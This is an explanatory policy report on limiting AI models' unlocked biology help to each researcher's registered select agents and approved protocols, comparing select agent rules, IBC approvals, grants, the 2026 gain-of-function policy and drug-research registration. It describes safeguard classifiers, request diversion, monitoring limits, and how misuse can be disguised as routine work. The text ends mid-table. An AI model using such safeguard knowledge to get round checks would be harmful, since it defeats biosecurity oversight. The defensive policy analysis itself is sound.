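# Limiting AI access in biology to a researcher's registered agents and approved projects

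## What would it mean to limit AI access to registered agents and approved projects?

Some AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run trusted access programs in biology that give vetted life scientists help that the public can't get from their models. A narrower program would limit that help to the organisms and projects each researcher already has permission to work on. It would follow the approach of a US rule on dangerous pathogens and toxins that the federal government lists as "select agents". ("Agent" here means a pathogen or toxin, not software.) An institution that wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must hold a registration, a federal certificate that specifies the agents, activities and places it covers. A registration for one bacterium does not cover another, and the proposal would limit the laboratory's AI account in the same way.

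A public health laboratory might be registered for a single listed bacterium and want to develop a faster diagnostic test for it. The laboratory also has an approved protocol, which is a written research plan that an oversight body has reviewed and authorized. At a research institution, that body is often the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews work with recombinant nucleic acids and, in many places, other biological hazards. In this example, the protocol covers designing the test and validating it on stored samples.

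Under the proposal, a model would help this laboratory work out why the test misses some samples, or plan the validation study. It would refuse the same help for a listed virus, because the laboratory has no registration for one. It would also refuse to help alter the bacterium, because altering it is not part of the protocol. The model would still answer any question from the laboratory that it answers for the public, whatever the organism, because the limit applies only to the extra help.

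Other requests are harder to classify. Laboratories often use a harmless relative of a dangerous bacterium as a stand-in, and the law does not require them to register it. A model that matched requests word for word against the list of registered agents would refuse to help with the safer organism. A good diagnostic test may also have to report which antibiotics will work, so staff will ask about drug resistance, and explaining how to detect resistance can involve explaining how it arises. A scientist may want to plan next year's grant application on a different pathogen. Federal rules require registration to possess, use or transfer the material, so an AI account tied to the registration would restrict reading and planning that the rules allow without one.

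### Why developers restrict biological help

Useful and harmful requests in biology can look alike, and a capable actor can disguise a dangerous task as routine research. Producers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and explains why the company released its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic's own assessments had found that the model could give a malicious actor significant "uplift", meaning capabilities not available to that person elsewhere.

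A safeguard classifier does the blocking. It is a smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks, diverts or flags those in restricted categories. Anthropic writes rules that separate permitted from restricted content, uses them to produce training data, trains the classifier on that data and tests it, including against attempts to trick it. When a request to Fable 5 triggers the classifier, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which has less biological ability. Anthropic deliberately set the boundary wide enough to include a margin of content that was very likely harmless. In August 2026 it narrowed that margin, and diversions fell by about 85% in its tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

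Better tuning will probably not solve the diagnostic laboratory's problem. Its questions concern a listed bacterium, a subject the classifier is meant to catch, and a stranger with bad intentions could ask them in the same words. The difference lies in who is asking and what they have permission to do, which a request does not reliably show. Developers therefore combine classifiers with other measures. In a safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic listed access controls and offline monitoring separately from its real-time classifiers. Offline monitoring analyzes stored traffic after the model has answered, so it can expose a pattern of misuse but cannot stop the first answer.

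Access programs deal with the problem by giving approved users kinds of biological assistance that a model refuses or diverts by default, known as unlocked capabilities. Unlocking them does not switch the safeguards off. According to OpenAI's *Life science research special access program*, approved institutions get more detailed answers in areas with both beneficial and harmful uses, but the models still block anything associated with weapons and the company still monitors for abuse. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company has set up a program with the US government for the advanced biology capabilities of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model.

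The effect of safeguard settings is easier to see in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has measured it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives results for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten simulated attack challenges with five attempts at each. For a user outside the program, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. On the tier for defensive work, they blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. On the tier for authorized attack simulation, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. So, at least in this field, a developer can vary how much it unlocks for different kinds of work. Participants in the attack-simulation tier may test only systems they are authorized to assess, a rule close to the biological proposal. The benchmark did not measure whether users follow that rule.

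### The scope statement and three kinds of grant

A developer that wanted to bind the laboratory's account to its approvals would need a record of them. This record, the scope statement, has four fields, which the laboratory might fill in as follows:

- People: the head of the laboratory and the four staff members whom the protocol names.
- Agents: the one registered bacterium and, if someone thought of it in time, the harmless relative.
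- Activities: design and validation of a diagnostic test.
- Period: from the approval of the protocol until it expires.

A scope check then tests whether a request, or a series of requests, fits the statement. The series matters because research can change direction gradually. A team that begins with a test for the bacterium may find an unusual strain and be studying how it causes disease six months later, without any single question having looked out of place. Drift is any movement beyond what the oversight body approved, whether sudden or gradual.

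A developer does not have to fill in all four fields. It can vet a person and allow help with all of biology, allow a person help with named agents only, or allow help with named agents only within a named project. The developer would handle the laboratory's requests differently under each option.

| Request from the diagnostic laboratory | Vetted person, all biology | Named agents | Named agents within a named project |
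|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the test for the registered bacterium | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Study how the same bacterium causes disease | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Develop a similar test for a second listed agent | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Help with a weapon | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Current company terms are closer to the broad end. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to "institutionally authorized" activities described in their approved application. The terms list activities ranging from vaccine development to bioinformatics and regulatory work, and they name no organisms, so this limit is broader than the project grant it resembles.

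A list of approved agents may not be enough, because much of the danger depends on what someone does with an agent. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into tiers by what an AI model could learn from it, and data on a single family of viruses can fall into several tiers. Plain genome sequences belong near the bottom, while data that link changes in a virus to its ability to spread or escape immunity belong near the top. If that ordering is right, a grant by agent alone puts a diagnostic test and the most worrying experiment on the same organism under one permission, and only the activities field separates them. The paper calls its tiers preliminary and notes that some models predict viral fitness well from sequences alone, which would count against the ordering.

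The argument for the narrowest grant comes from least privilege, the computer security principle that an account should be able to do only what its holder's work needs. This limits the damage if an account is compromised. A thief who steals the password of a scientist vetted for all biology gets everything the developer has unlocked, for every pathogen, while one who steals the diagnostic laboratory's password gets help only with a diagnostic test. A narrow grant also makes misuse easier to notice, because a sudden interest in a second pathogen stands out on an account cleared for one bacterium but not on one cleared for all biology.

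Least privilege, though, offers the most protection when the approved work is low-risk. If a vetted scientist's approved project already involves a dangerous agent and risky techniques, its scope would cover most of the AI help he needed for misuse. Whether the protection is worth the extra refusals and paperwork is a separate question.

In *Request access*, the form for its life sciences model GPT‑Rosalind, OpenAI already expects institutions to enforce "least-privilege access" and to admit only individuals with "a defined, approved need". The institution decides which of its staff get access, but the form does not bar someone admitted for work on one organism from getting help with another.

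### How far the idea has gone in print

No one appears to have published the full proposal, in which a researcher's registration and approved protocol would set the limits of their AI account. Most writing on access considers only what kind of user should get it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), for instance, reports a proposal to give "qualified defensive actors" privileged access to frontier models. Two papers from early 2026 also address what the user intends to do.

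*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sorts specialized tools that make predictions or designs from biological data into four risk levels. What a user must show depends on the risk level and the form of access. To download a complete tool at the highest level, a user needs a specific project that requires it. The developer would check grant documents, look for institutional support or oversight of the project, and contact a colleague who knows the plans. To use the same tool through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send queries without holding a copy, a user needs only "a reason to access the tool". Here the developer would mostly check the person, first through a video call or an identity document, then through publications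 or conference attendance. The developer would ask for an explanation of the intended work mainly when these checks give no assurance.

The difference matters for the proposal because users reach the large commercial models through a company's servers. By analogy, under the NTI framework they would have to give a reason for access but not name a project. Carter and Butchello can require less because the host of an API keeps monitoring its use. They suggest, for example, that a host might flag a user of a general-purpose tool who asks for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, or for anything outside the tool's typical use. This resembles the scope check, but it compares the request with what people usually do with the tool rather than with what this user has approval to do.

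Carter and Butchello do not ask for a select agent registration at any level. They observe that companies selling synthetic DNA are stricter and often want signed approval from the customer's institutional biosafety officer for orders that resemble a pathogen or toxin. The tightest arrangement in their case studies gives users no direct access. A US national laboratory has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the American population, and when a federal agency wants a scenario, the laboratory runs the model and briefs the agency on the result. This arrangement has become a bottleneck because each run needs so much computing. Carter and Butchello's framework draws on interviews and a workshop, and the paper reports no trial of whether the checks keep the wrong people out.

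The other paper, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), proposes five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels, for newly created data that could train a biological model. Higher tiers place stricter requirements on use. Level 1 requires a log of the user's intent, and Level 3 requires approval of the use. From Level 3 upward, the data would sit in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system to which scientists bring their code and from which only checked results leave. User agreements there limit each person to public-interest projects. By default, the environment stores only the variables that the stated aims require. This applies least privilege to data, with the project setting the limit. It is the closest either paper comes to the narrowest grant, though it limits data rather than a model's help.

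The Biosecurity Data Levels have no link to registrations either, and the two systems would often lead to different restrictions. Every restricted tier concerns viruses, while the select agent list also includes bacteria and toxins. Data from the diagnostic laboratory's bacterium would be Level 0, which has no restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that US oversight has asked local committees to apply vague standards, and that biosafety committees and similar self-regulatory bodies may not be objective enough about the research they review. They want an independent national board to write the rules and a neutral body to hear appeals. If they are right, a scope statement based on an approved protocol would have the same weaknesses as the committee's review.

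## How does a select agent registration bind a laboratory?

A registered laboratory needs federal approval before it adds an agent or changes its work. Registration is also legally enforceable, unlike most other oversight of biology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), no overarching US law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties beyond those of the Federal Select Agent Program. Other federal policies mostly bind a laboratory through the terms of its grants.

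Two departments run the program. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), regulates agents that threaten people. The Department of Agriculture, through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), regulates agents that threaten animals or plants. Both departments regulate agents that threaten both people and animals. APHIS's regulations, *7 CFR Part 331* for plants and *9 CFR Part 121* for animals, have nearly the same section headings as the HHS regulation, 42 CFR 73. The HHS procedure starts with an application, according to the August 2026 version of eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online text of the regulation.

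### Application, people and certificate

If the public health laboratory with the single listed bacterium were applying for the first time, it would fill in a form about its facility, the agents it wants to hold, the people who will have access, their planned work and the rooms they will use. Program staff would review the form and inspect the site before issuing a certificate. The process can take years. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report states that 15 applications were under review in 2024, of which 12 had arrived in earlier years, including two in 2019. The program approved seven of the 15 in 2024.

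The laboratory must name a responsible official with the authority to make the institution comply. This person must be physically present at the site, since the regulation does not allow supervision by telephone or video alone. The official must also ensure that someone inspects every registered space each year. If the official leaves, the institution may not continue using its agents until it has appointed a successor with federal clearance.

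Everyone who will have access to the bacterium also needs clearance, which depends on a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by the FBI for "restricted persons", whom a federal statute bars from handling select agents. HHS can also deny clearance to anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. The program granted 4,210 access approvals in 2024 and barred 18 people. An approval lasts at most three years. For "Tier 1" agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, the institution must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues.

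The certificate is valid for only one location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings, and for no more than three years. An institution must meet the security and safety rules for every agent on its certificate, even those it does not possess, so it has a reason to keep the list short. A scope statement for an AI account would not carry such requirements, so scientists could list every agent they might someday study. A developer that accepted those lists would end up granting access to nearly all of biology.

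### Changes and transfers

The responsible official must apply for an amendment before the laboratory adds an agent or alters its work, and the laboratory may not make the change until the program approves it in writing. The program can require another inspection first. It approved 960 amendments in 2024, about four for each of the 230 registered institutions. Of those amendments, 551 modified an existing "work objective", the description of what a scientist plans to do, and 126 added a new one.

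Even research under the strictest oversight changes often, so an AI account based on a registration certificate copied only at sign-up would soon be out of date. The program keeps current registrations in a secure database, which registered institutions use to file changes and track their requests. An AI developer would need access to that database or have to rely on each laboratory to report its amendments.

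The program must authorize each shipment of an agent to another laboratory in advance, and the recipient must already be registered for that agent. The authorization lasts 30 days but lapses immediately if the facts it was based on change, such as the recipient's registration. Once the agent arrives, the recipient has two business days to confirm receipt. The program approved 231 transfers in 2024, and institutions completed 188.

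### Experiments that need separate approval

Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval from HHS for "restricted experiments". These include deliberately giving an agent a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make the disease harder to control. Working with DNA that contains genes for extremely lethal toxins is also restricted, as is creating hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The diagnostic laboratory could check stored samples for resistance under its ordinary registration, but it might need separate approval to create a resistant strain to test against.

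From 2014 to 2021, the CDC division that handles select agents received 113 requests for experiments that might be restricted, according to figures cited in *Catching bugs*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy study of the program (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023). Only 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment, and the government refused eight of those because they could have compromised disease control in humans.

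Some institutions were probably being cautious, but the other 93 requests suggest that scientists who know their own experiments well still have trouble telling which ones are restricted. An AI scope check would have to make a similar judgment from a few sentences typed into a chat. A developer could avoid some of this difficulty by copying the rule's structure. The scope statement would allow the AI to help with ordinary work on an agent, but not with restricted experiments until the laboratory produced the written approval from HHS.

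### What the registration leaves out

HHS can exclude a weakened strain from the rules if it decides that the strain poses no severe threat. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* lists the excluded strains. The rules apply again if someone restores or increases the strain's virulence. If a laboratory's harmless stand-in is an excluded strain, the scope statement should include the same condition.

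Small amounts of toxin are also exempt. For each listed toxin, the regulation limits how much one principal investigator, the scientist who directs a project, may control without registering. Anyone who supplies an exempt amount must document the recipient's identity and claimed legitimate need, and must report suspicious activity. A toxin researcher below the limit is therefore working legally but has no certificate that could determine what an AI account may access.

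A diagnostic laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not need to register if it reports the finding, secures the agent and, in most cases, transfers or destroys it within seven days. The first laboratory to identify the disease in an outbreak may therefore have no registration to show an AI developer. HHS can also exempt a laboratory from the rules for 30 days to respond to a public health emergency, and can extend the exemption once.

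The list also changes. An HHS rule published on December 17, 2024, moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 and removed three species of *Brucella*, a genus of bacteria that infect livestock and people (Federal Register, 2024). Federal Register notices give the rule's effective date as January 16, 2025. HHS left other proposed changes to a separate rule, and the August 2026 text of 42 CFR 73 shows no later amendment to its lists.

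In 2024 those three species were the agents most often registered with CDC. A laboratory that held no other select agent could drop its registration in January 2025 without changing its research. If a developer had tied the laboratory's AI account to that registration, the laboratory would have lost the basis for its access just as the government decided that the work needed less control. A developer could prevent this by accepting another approval for agents that leave the list.

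### Inspections, penalties and results

HHS may inspect a registered site without notice and copy its records. The laboratory must also provide related information on request, which can include biosafety committee minutes and approved protocols. Inspectors can then compare what the committee authorized with what the certificate allows and what the staff are doing.

If a laboratory breaks the rules, the program can agree on a voluntary correction plan with it, or suspend or revoke its registration. After a suspension or revocation, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow instructions on what to do with them. It can appeal, but a revocation stays in force until HHS makes its final decision. The HHS inspector general can impose fines, and the program refers possible crimes to the FBI.

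The Federal Select Agent Program seldom uses its strongest penalties. In 2024 it carried out 196 inspections and suspended or revoked no registrations. One institution entered a correction plan, APHIS investigators received one referral, and the FBI received 14 matters for possible investigation. The 2025 figures are less detailed. The program issued 164 final inspection reports that year, down from 197 in 2024, but it warns that the number of reports does not equal the number of inspections. A lapse in federal funding also limited its operations for 43 days in 2025. Twice that year, the program told institutions to take immediate action over a serious violation.

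The program says the small number of compliance problems shows that most registered institutions follow the rules. It also reports that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. This is a good record, but all the figures come from the regulator. Few suspensions could mean that laboratories comply, that inspectors miss violations, or that inspectors prefer to negotiate corrections, and the published totals are not detailed enough to show which.

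Anderson-Samways and Acharya assessed the program from outside, though much of their assessment rests on the views of former insiders. They reviewed the literature and interviewed three former CDC officials who had spent years or decades as inspectors for the program. One now holds a senior post at a high-containment laboratory that the program inspects. All three considered registration effective. One former inspector said that wherever she had known of serious problems at maximum-containment institutions, the program had shut them down. The official at the high-containment laboratory agreed that registration was necessary but called it arduous, and said that one of her scientists faced a wait of about a year.

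The authors conclude that the program has made the world safer, partly because it suspended or revoked ten registrations from 2003 through 2016. They call this a reasonably high proportion of the roughly 300 institutions registered in 2016, but the ten cases span 14 years, an average of less than one a year. The cases show that some laboratories broke the rules and that the program acted, but the number of thefts or accidents it prevented is unknown. The eight refused experiments are stronger evidence of an effect, because those laboratories had asked to do the work and the government did not allow it.

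Their main criticism is that the program works from a list of known dangers and so misses pathogens that someone might engineer. They prefer Canada's system, which has a list but also requires a license, based on a risk assessment, for potentially dangerous work with new engineered pathogens. Their lessons for AI are about licensing the companies that build it rather than limiting users. An unlisted pathogen needs no registration under the select agent rules, but the AI proposal would still block help with it by default if the developer's classifier caught the request. This would mainly affect legitimate scientists who study unlisted pathogens, because they would have no registration to unlock that help.

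### From the certificate to a scope statement

The certificate and its supporting records could provide the information for all four fields of a scope statement, but the developer would still have to make a decision about each field.

| Field | What the registration supplies | What the developer would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| People | Everyone with access to the agent, each with federal clearance | Whether to admit colleagues who work only with data |
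| Agents | Each listed agent, including genetically modified forms | Whether to add harmless relatives and excluded strains |
| Activities | The work objectives, plus any approval for a restricted experiment | How closely a request must match a work objective |
| Period | Up to three years for the certificate and for each person's clearance | How to find out when either ends early |

The least obvious gap is in the registration's list of people. Under the regulation, people have access to an agent if they possess it or can get it. A computational biologist who analyzes the bacterium's genome from another building needs no clearance and may not be on the registration, yet could use AI more than anyone else in the group. An AI developer that admitted only cleared people would exclude this scientist, while admitting the whole team would let in some users the FBI had not checked.

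The scope statement has no field for location. The regulation limits work to a specific place because locks, barriers and alarms protect the agent there. A developer could restrict an account to the institution's network, but a user could still take the AI's answers out of the building.

### Material and information

Physical control works partly because a vial can be in only one place at a time. A registered laboratory must keep an inventory of each agent in long-term storage, with its source, its location, who took it out, when it came back and what they used it for. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, one laboratory recovered its missing material and the other eight cases were record-keeping problems. Investigators could resolve the cases because they could count the physical material. When the program revokes a registration, it can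 order the laboratory to give up or destroy the agents it holds.

An AI model's answer is much harder to control. The researcher can copy it, email it or remember it, and still has it after the developer closes the account. The answer may also work for a different organism. A plan for validating a diagnostic test for one bacterium would need only modest changes to suit another, so a limit to one agent restricts what the researcher can ask about but not which organisms they apply the answer to. The limit protects very little when the help is with general laboratory methods, and more when it depends on the details of a particular organism, such as why a test misses certain strains.

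The contrast is limited because bacteria and viruses multiply. Someone could take a tiny amount from a working culture and grow more without changing the number of vials in the freezer, and the inventory rule for living agents covers only long-term storage. Toxins do not multiply, and the regulation requires a running account of their quantity. For living agents, the program therefore depends heavily on vetting people and controlling who enters the room. An AI developer can also vet people, and it can keep a complete record of every question and answer, whereas a federal inspector mostly sees records that the laboratory has kept. The developer's record can reveal misuse, but the developer can't take back an answer it has already given.

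A developer therefore needs to exercise most of its control before the model answers, much as the select agent program authorizes a transfer before the agent leaves the building. Officials approved 231 transfers nationwide in 2024, but a single busy laboratory could send a model that many requests in a week. Officials could not review every request, so software would have to do most of the checking.

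The select agent rules contain one provision on information. A registered laboratory's security plan must give users access to select agent files, equipment and applications only as their roles require, and must change that access when their roles change. The law therefore already requires these laboratories to apply the principle of least privilege. However, the provision was written for the laboratory's own systems, and the regulation does not mention accounts with outside AI companies or restrict what an authorized person does with knowledge gained from the files.

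## Which other approvals could define a researcher's scope, and whom do they miss?

Few US institutions hold a select agent registration, so most life scientists would have to show an AI developer some other record. A US researcher is most likely to have an IBC approval or a grant award, and a federal policy of July 2026 adds another review for risky projects. Each could fill part of a scope statement, but none was designed to tell an outside company what a scientist may work on, and some scientists have none of them.

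### Institutional biosafety committees

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, requires institutions it supports to follow the NIH Guidelines and have an institutional biosafety committee if they work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. The committee checks that the procedures, project, personnel and facilities are adequate, according to *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a section of the NIH's grant terms. The Guidelines do not require review of work that involves no such nucleic acids, so if the diagnostic laboratory only tests stored samples of a naturally occurring bacterium, it may have no approved protocol unless local policy requires one.

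NIH proposes to widen the review. Its draft policy, in *Request for Comment* (2026), would replace the Guidelines and cover naturally occurring microbes that cause human disease, toxins, prions, and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. It would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money, even if someone else pays for it. NIH is taking comments until October 19, 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

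The draft limits an approval to three years, after which the scientist must submit the project again for a full review. Practice now varies. According to *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)*, a University at Albany page for researchers, the committee there decides how often to review a protocol, and the university asks scientists to confirm each year that the work continues. A developer therefore could not assume one standard period for the scope statement.

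Part of the record is public because institutions must post the minutes of institutional biosafety committee meetings held since June 1, 2025, on their websites. In a draft template for those minutes, NIH (2026) asks for the principal investigator's name, a tracking number, the agent, the planned manipulations, the biosafety level (the degree of containment) and the committee's vote. Institutions may redact trade secrets and details that would compromise security. They may not redact investigators' names or agents, including select agents, that are widely known from other public sources.

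A developer could use these minutes to confirm the diagnostic laboratory's agent and the outline of its work. They would be less useful for the other two fields, staff and end date, because the template names the principal investigator but not the staff and has no entry for when an approval ends. The minutes could also wrongly suggest that work may begin, because a committee can approve a project on condition that the laboratory first fixes something, and confirmation of the fix appears in a later meeting's minutes.

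Approval records for lower-risk work might contain even less detail. NIH's draft would let one member or a small group approve some projects for the whole committee, which the current rules forbid, according to a comparison from NIH (2026). The committee could then attach a list of those approvals to its minutes.

An AI developer has to judge how useful AI help with a project would be to someone planning harm. IBC approval shows that an institution has reviewed real work by a real scientist, but it does not settle that question, because the committee mainly assesses whether an accident could infect a worker or release an organism, and what containment would prevent that. A harmless relative of a dangerous bacterium needs little containment, but some methods that a scientist learns on it would also work on the dangerous one.

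### Grant awards

A grant award is better evidence of who is on a project and how long it will last. The funding agency sets the dates, and the July 2026 policy requires applicants for federal life sciences money to name their key personnel and report changes in aims or staff. Public databases list many federal awards with the investigator's name and a summary, so a developer can often confirm that a grant exists without contacting anyone.

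A grant only loosely limits a researcher's activities, though. The agency decides whether research is worth paying for, and applicants have good reason to describe their aims broadly because they can't predict their results. An aim to understand how a family of bacteria causes disease would justify almost any question about that family. A grant also may not match a single approved protocol. The University at Albany asks for a new IBC application when a funding proposal includes work that the committee has already reviewed, so one line of research can have several records. The developer would have to decide which of them sets the scope.

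### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated July 20, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which is work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible, resistant to treatment or harder to detect. A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers projects that could lead to one of these outcomes. Federal agencies may fund such a project only after an independent panel has checked that it is not prohibited.

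The review starts with the principal investigator, who must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the investigator and an institutional review entity, a group of at least five people with life sciences expertise, analyze the risks and benefits before the proposal goes to the agency. If the agency is interested, the investigator and the review entity add a fuller assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The panel should then make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Once the project is funded, the review entity checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan.

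Most scientists would end this process with a negative attestation, a statement that their proposal is in neither category. It is of limited use to an AI developer because the applicant writes it. But the institution must certify it, the panel may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, and the recipient can lose its federal research funding over a deliberately false one. The few scientists with a risk mitigation plan would have a more useful record. The plan describes changes to the experiments that keep them within the policy, so a developer could use it to decide both what to allow and what to refuse.

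A developer could not check either document independently. Agencies keep the attestations for audit by two White House offices, and the panel's annual public report must leave out security-sensitive information and details that identify individuals, so the scientist's institution would have to supply a copy.

### From agent names to outcomes

Earlier US policies on risky research relied mainly on lists of agents and types of experiment. The new policy applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm, and UCLA (2026) tells its researchers that the policy covers all biological agents. A law firm writing on Mondaq concludes that neither the policy's prohibited category nor its potential category can be reduced to a simple list of pathogens.

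This weakens a scheme that depends on agent names. An account limited only by agent would permit help with altering the diagnostic laboratory's bacterium so that the test no longer detected it, which would be one of the seven outcomes. The developer can also infer little from an organism's absence from a list, since work on unlisted organisms can be prohibited. The agents field would still be useful because the policy leaves the select agent rules in force, and those rules are based on a list. But the developer would have to add the seven outcomes to the activities field as exclusions for every agent.

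Such exclusions are hard to apply. A project counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research if experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". When the diagnostic laboratory asks why its test misses some strains, a good answer identifies the differences that let those strains escape detection. The laboratory would use that answer to repair the test, but someone else could use it to defeat the test.

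RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria that both experts and AI systems could use in reviews. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the advocacy group Biosafety Now, welcomes case-by-case review of uncertain projects because lists can't cover everything that research will produce. He has a good case for the federal panel, which has weeks to consider each project. An AI model has to answer in seconds, so a developer would need something closer to RAND's criteria.

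The policy's details are still unsettled. One section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ends on November 17, 2026. In early September, NIH's status page, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, still described the agency's own requirements as pending, and projects NIH had flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research remained paused. No agency appears to have published its guidance since. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities, so few scientists can yet have a record from this process to show a developer.

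### The drug research precedent

US drug law already ties a scientist's approval to specific substances and a specific project. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers researchers who work with Schedule I substances, such as heroin and LSD, which are under the strictest federal controls. The DEA's regulation, 21 CFR 1301.18, requires applicants to submit a protocol that gives the purpose of the research, each substance and the amount needed, the planned experiments, the location and the security arrangements. The Department of Health and Human Services assesses the scientist's qualifications and the merits of the protocol. Registration lasts one year, and work beyond the protocol requires a supplementary protocol. Together with the applicant's name, these details supply the four fields of a scope statement.

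Congress loosened this arrangement in the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025, which also placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I permanently. If a project has certain kinds of federal funding, or is a drug study under Food and Drug Administration rules, the scientist can now send the DEA a notice that identifies the substance, the quantity and the federal backing. If the scientist already holds a DEA registration for research on Schedule I or II substances, work can begin 30 days later. Otherwise, the DEA has 45 days to register the applicant or start proceedings to deny the application. The Act also lets some colleagues at the same institution work without separate registrations.

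The change suggests that Congress thought the full process was too slow for projects that another federal body had already examined. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could accept a grant or an IBC approval in place of its own review of the science. As with select agents, the analogy is limited because a model's answer is harder to control than a physical substance.

### Canada's license

In the United States, whether a biological project needs approval often depends on who funds it. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, by contrast, applies to universities and private companies alike. The Public Health Agency of Canada licenses facilities that work with certain toxins or with human pathogens above the lowest of the risk groups, which rank pathogens by the danger they pose. The license holder must keep a list of the people with access to the facility, and those who handle the most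 security-sensitive agents need a clearance.

A Canadian license would give an AI developer a record for many private laboratories whose US counterparts have no equivalent. Its scope would not always be narrow, because a license can cover a whole risk group instead of individual pathogens. It also authorizes kinds of activity at a facility, so it does not normally confine a scientist to one project. It would therefore be better suited to granting AI access by agent or risk group than by project. Because the law regulates pathogens and toxins themselves, it leaves out scientists who work only with data.

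### Who has no approval to show

Computational biologists, who may be among the heaviest users of AI, have the fewest approvals. NIH's draft covers laboratory research. The July 2026 policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but it prohibits purely computational research only if the work involves foreign countries, institutions or individuals the government has designated as of concern. A computational biologist with federal money would at least have a grant and a written attestation, while one without it might have only a job title. A developer that required an approved protocol would exclude both.

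Private companies are the next large group that these approvals often miss. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal policies and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research. NIH's draft would reach privately funded projects only at institutions that also receive NIH money, and the July policy "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent oversight. Companies that hold select agents must still register, but a privately funded start-up working on unlisted bacteria may have an IBC by choice, or no committee at all. Drug and vaccine development depends heavily on such firms, so leaving them out would remove much of the benefit of unlocking AI help.

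Approvals may come too late for research on newly found agents. Under NIH's draft, an IBC could not approve research on an emerging pathogen with no recommended containment level until NIH had set one. Early in an outbreak, the scientists with the most urgent questions might have no approval that names the agent. The July policy allows for an expedited review within 30 days, but even that is slow in an epidemic. A developer could add a new pathogen to existing scope statements for a short period, much as HHS can temporarily exempt laboratories from the select agent rules in an emergency.

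The draft would also remove some scientists from NIH's biosafety rules, because it excludes genetically modified plants, some of which now need IBC approval, and plant pathogens that do not cause human disease. A crop scientist could lose the usual evidence of oversight for reasons unrelated to the danger of AI help.

Outside the United States, some countries issue licenses like Canada's, and others have no equivalent approval. A developer could refuse scientists in countries without one, but that would deny help to places that may need it badly in an outbreak. If it accepted weaker evidence from those scientists, an impostor would have a reason to claim to work in one of those countries.

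### Confirming an approval

Even a scientist with a current approval may find it hard to prove to a developer's satisfaction, because IBC records describe research in ordinary prose. NIH's sample entry for the minutes takes two paragraphs to describe work with two viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells). A single project can include several organisms and methods. Someone has to turn that prose into a scope statement and decide whether a closely related method counts. The scientist would tend to read the text more broadly than a cautious developer would.

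The record may also be out of date. Committees approve amendments at later meetings, so a developer would have to find the original entry and every amendment to know the current scope. There is no shared registry. Each institution must post the minutes on its own website, and NIH does not allow an outside company that runs an IBC to host them. NIH's draft would require institutions to give NIH links to their minutes and contact details for their committees. This would make the right office easier to find, but a person would still have to read the minutes.

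The law also makes select agent registrations hard to verify. A federal statute, 42 U.S.C. 262a, bars the agencies that run the program from releasing records under the Freedom of Information Act that reveal a registrant's identity or location, or which listed agents it holds. The statute doesn't stop a laboratory from showing a developer its own certificate, but the developer can't look the laboratory up, so a forged or expired certificate might pass.

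A developer could try to solve these problems in three ways.

| Method | What the developer receives | How it learns that an approval has ended | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional attestation | A signed statement from the researcher's institution | The institution reports it | The institution wants its staff to have access |
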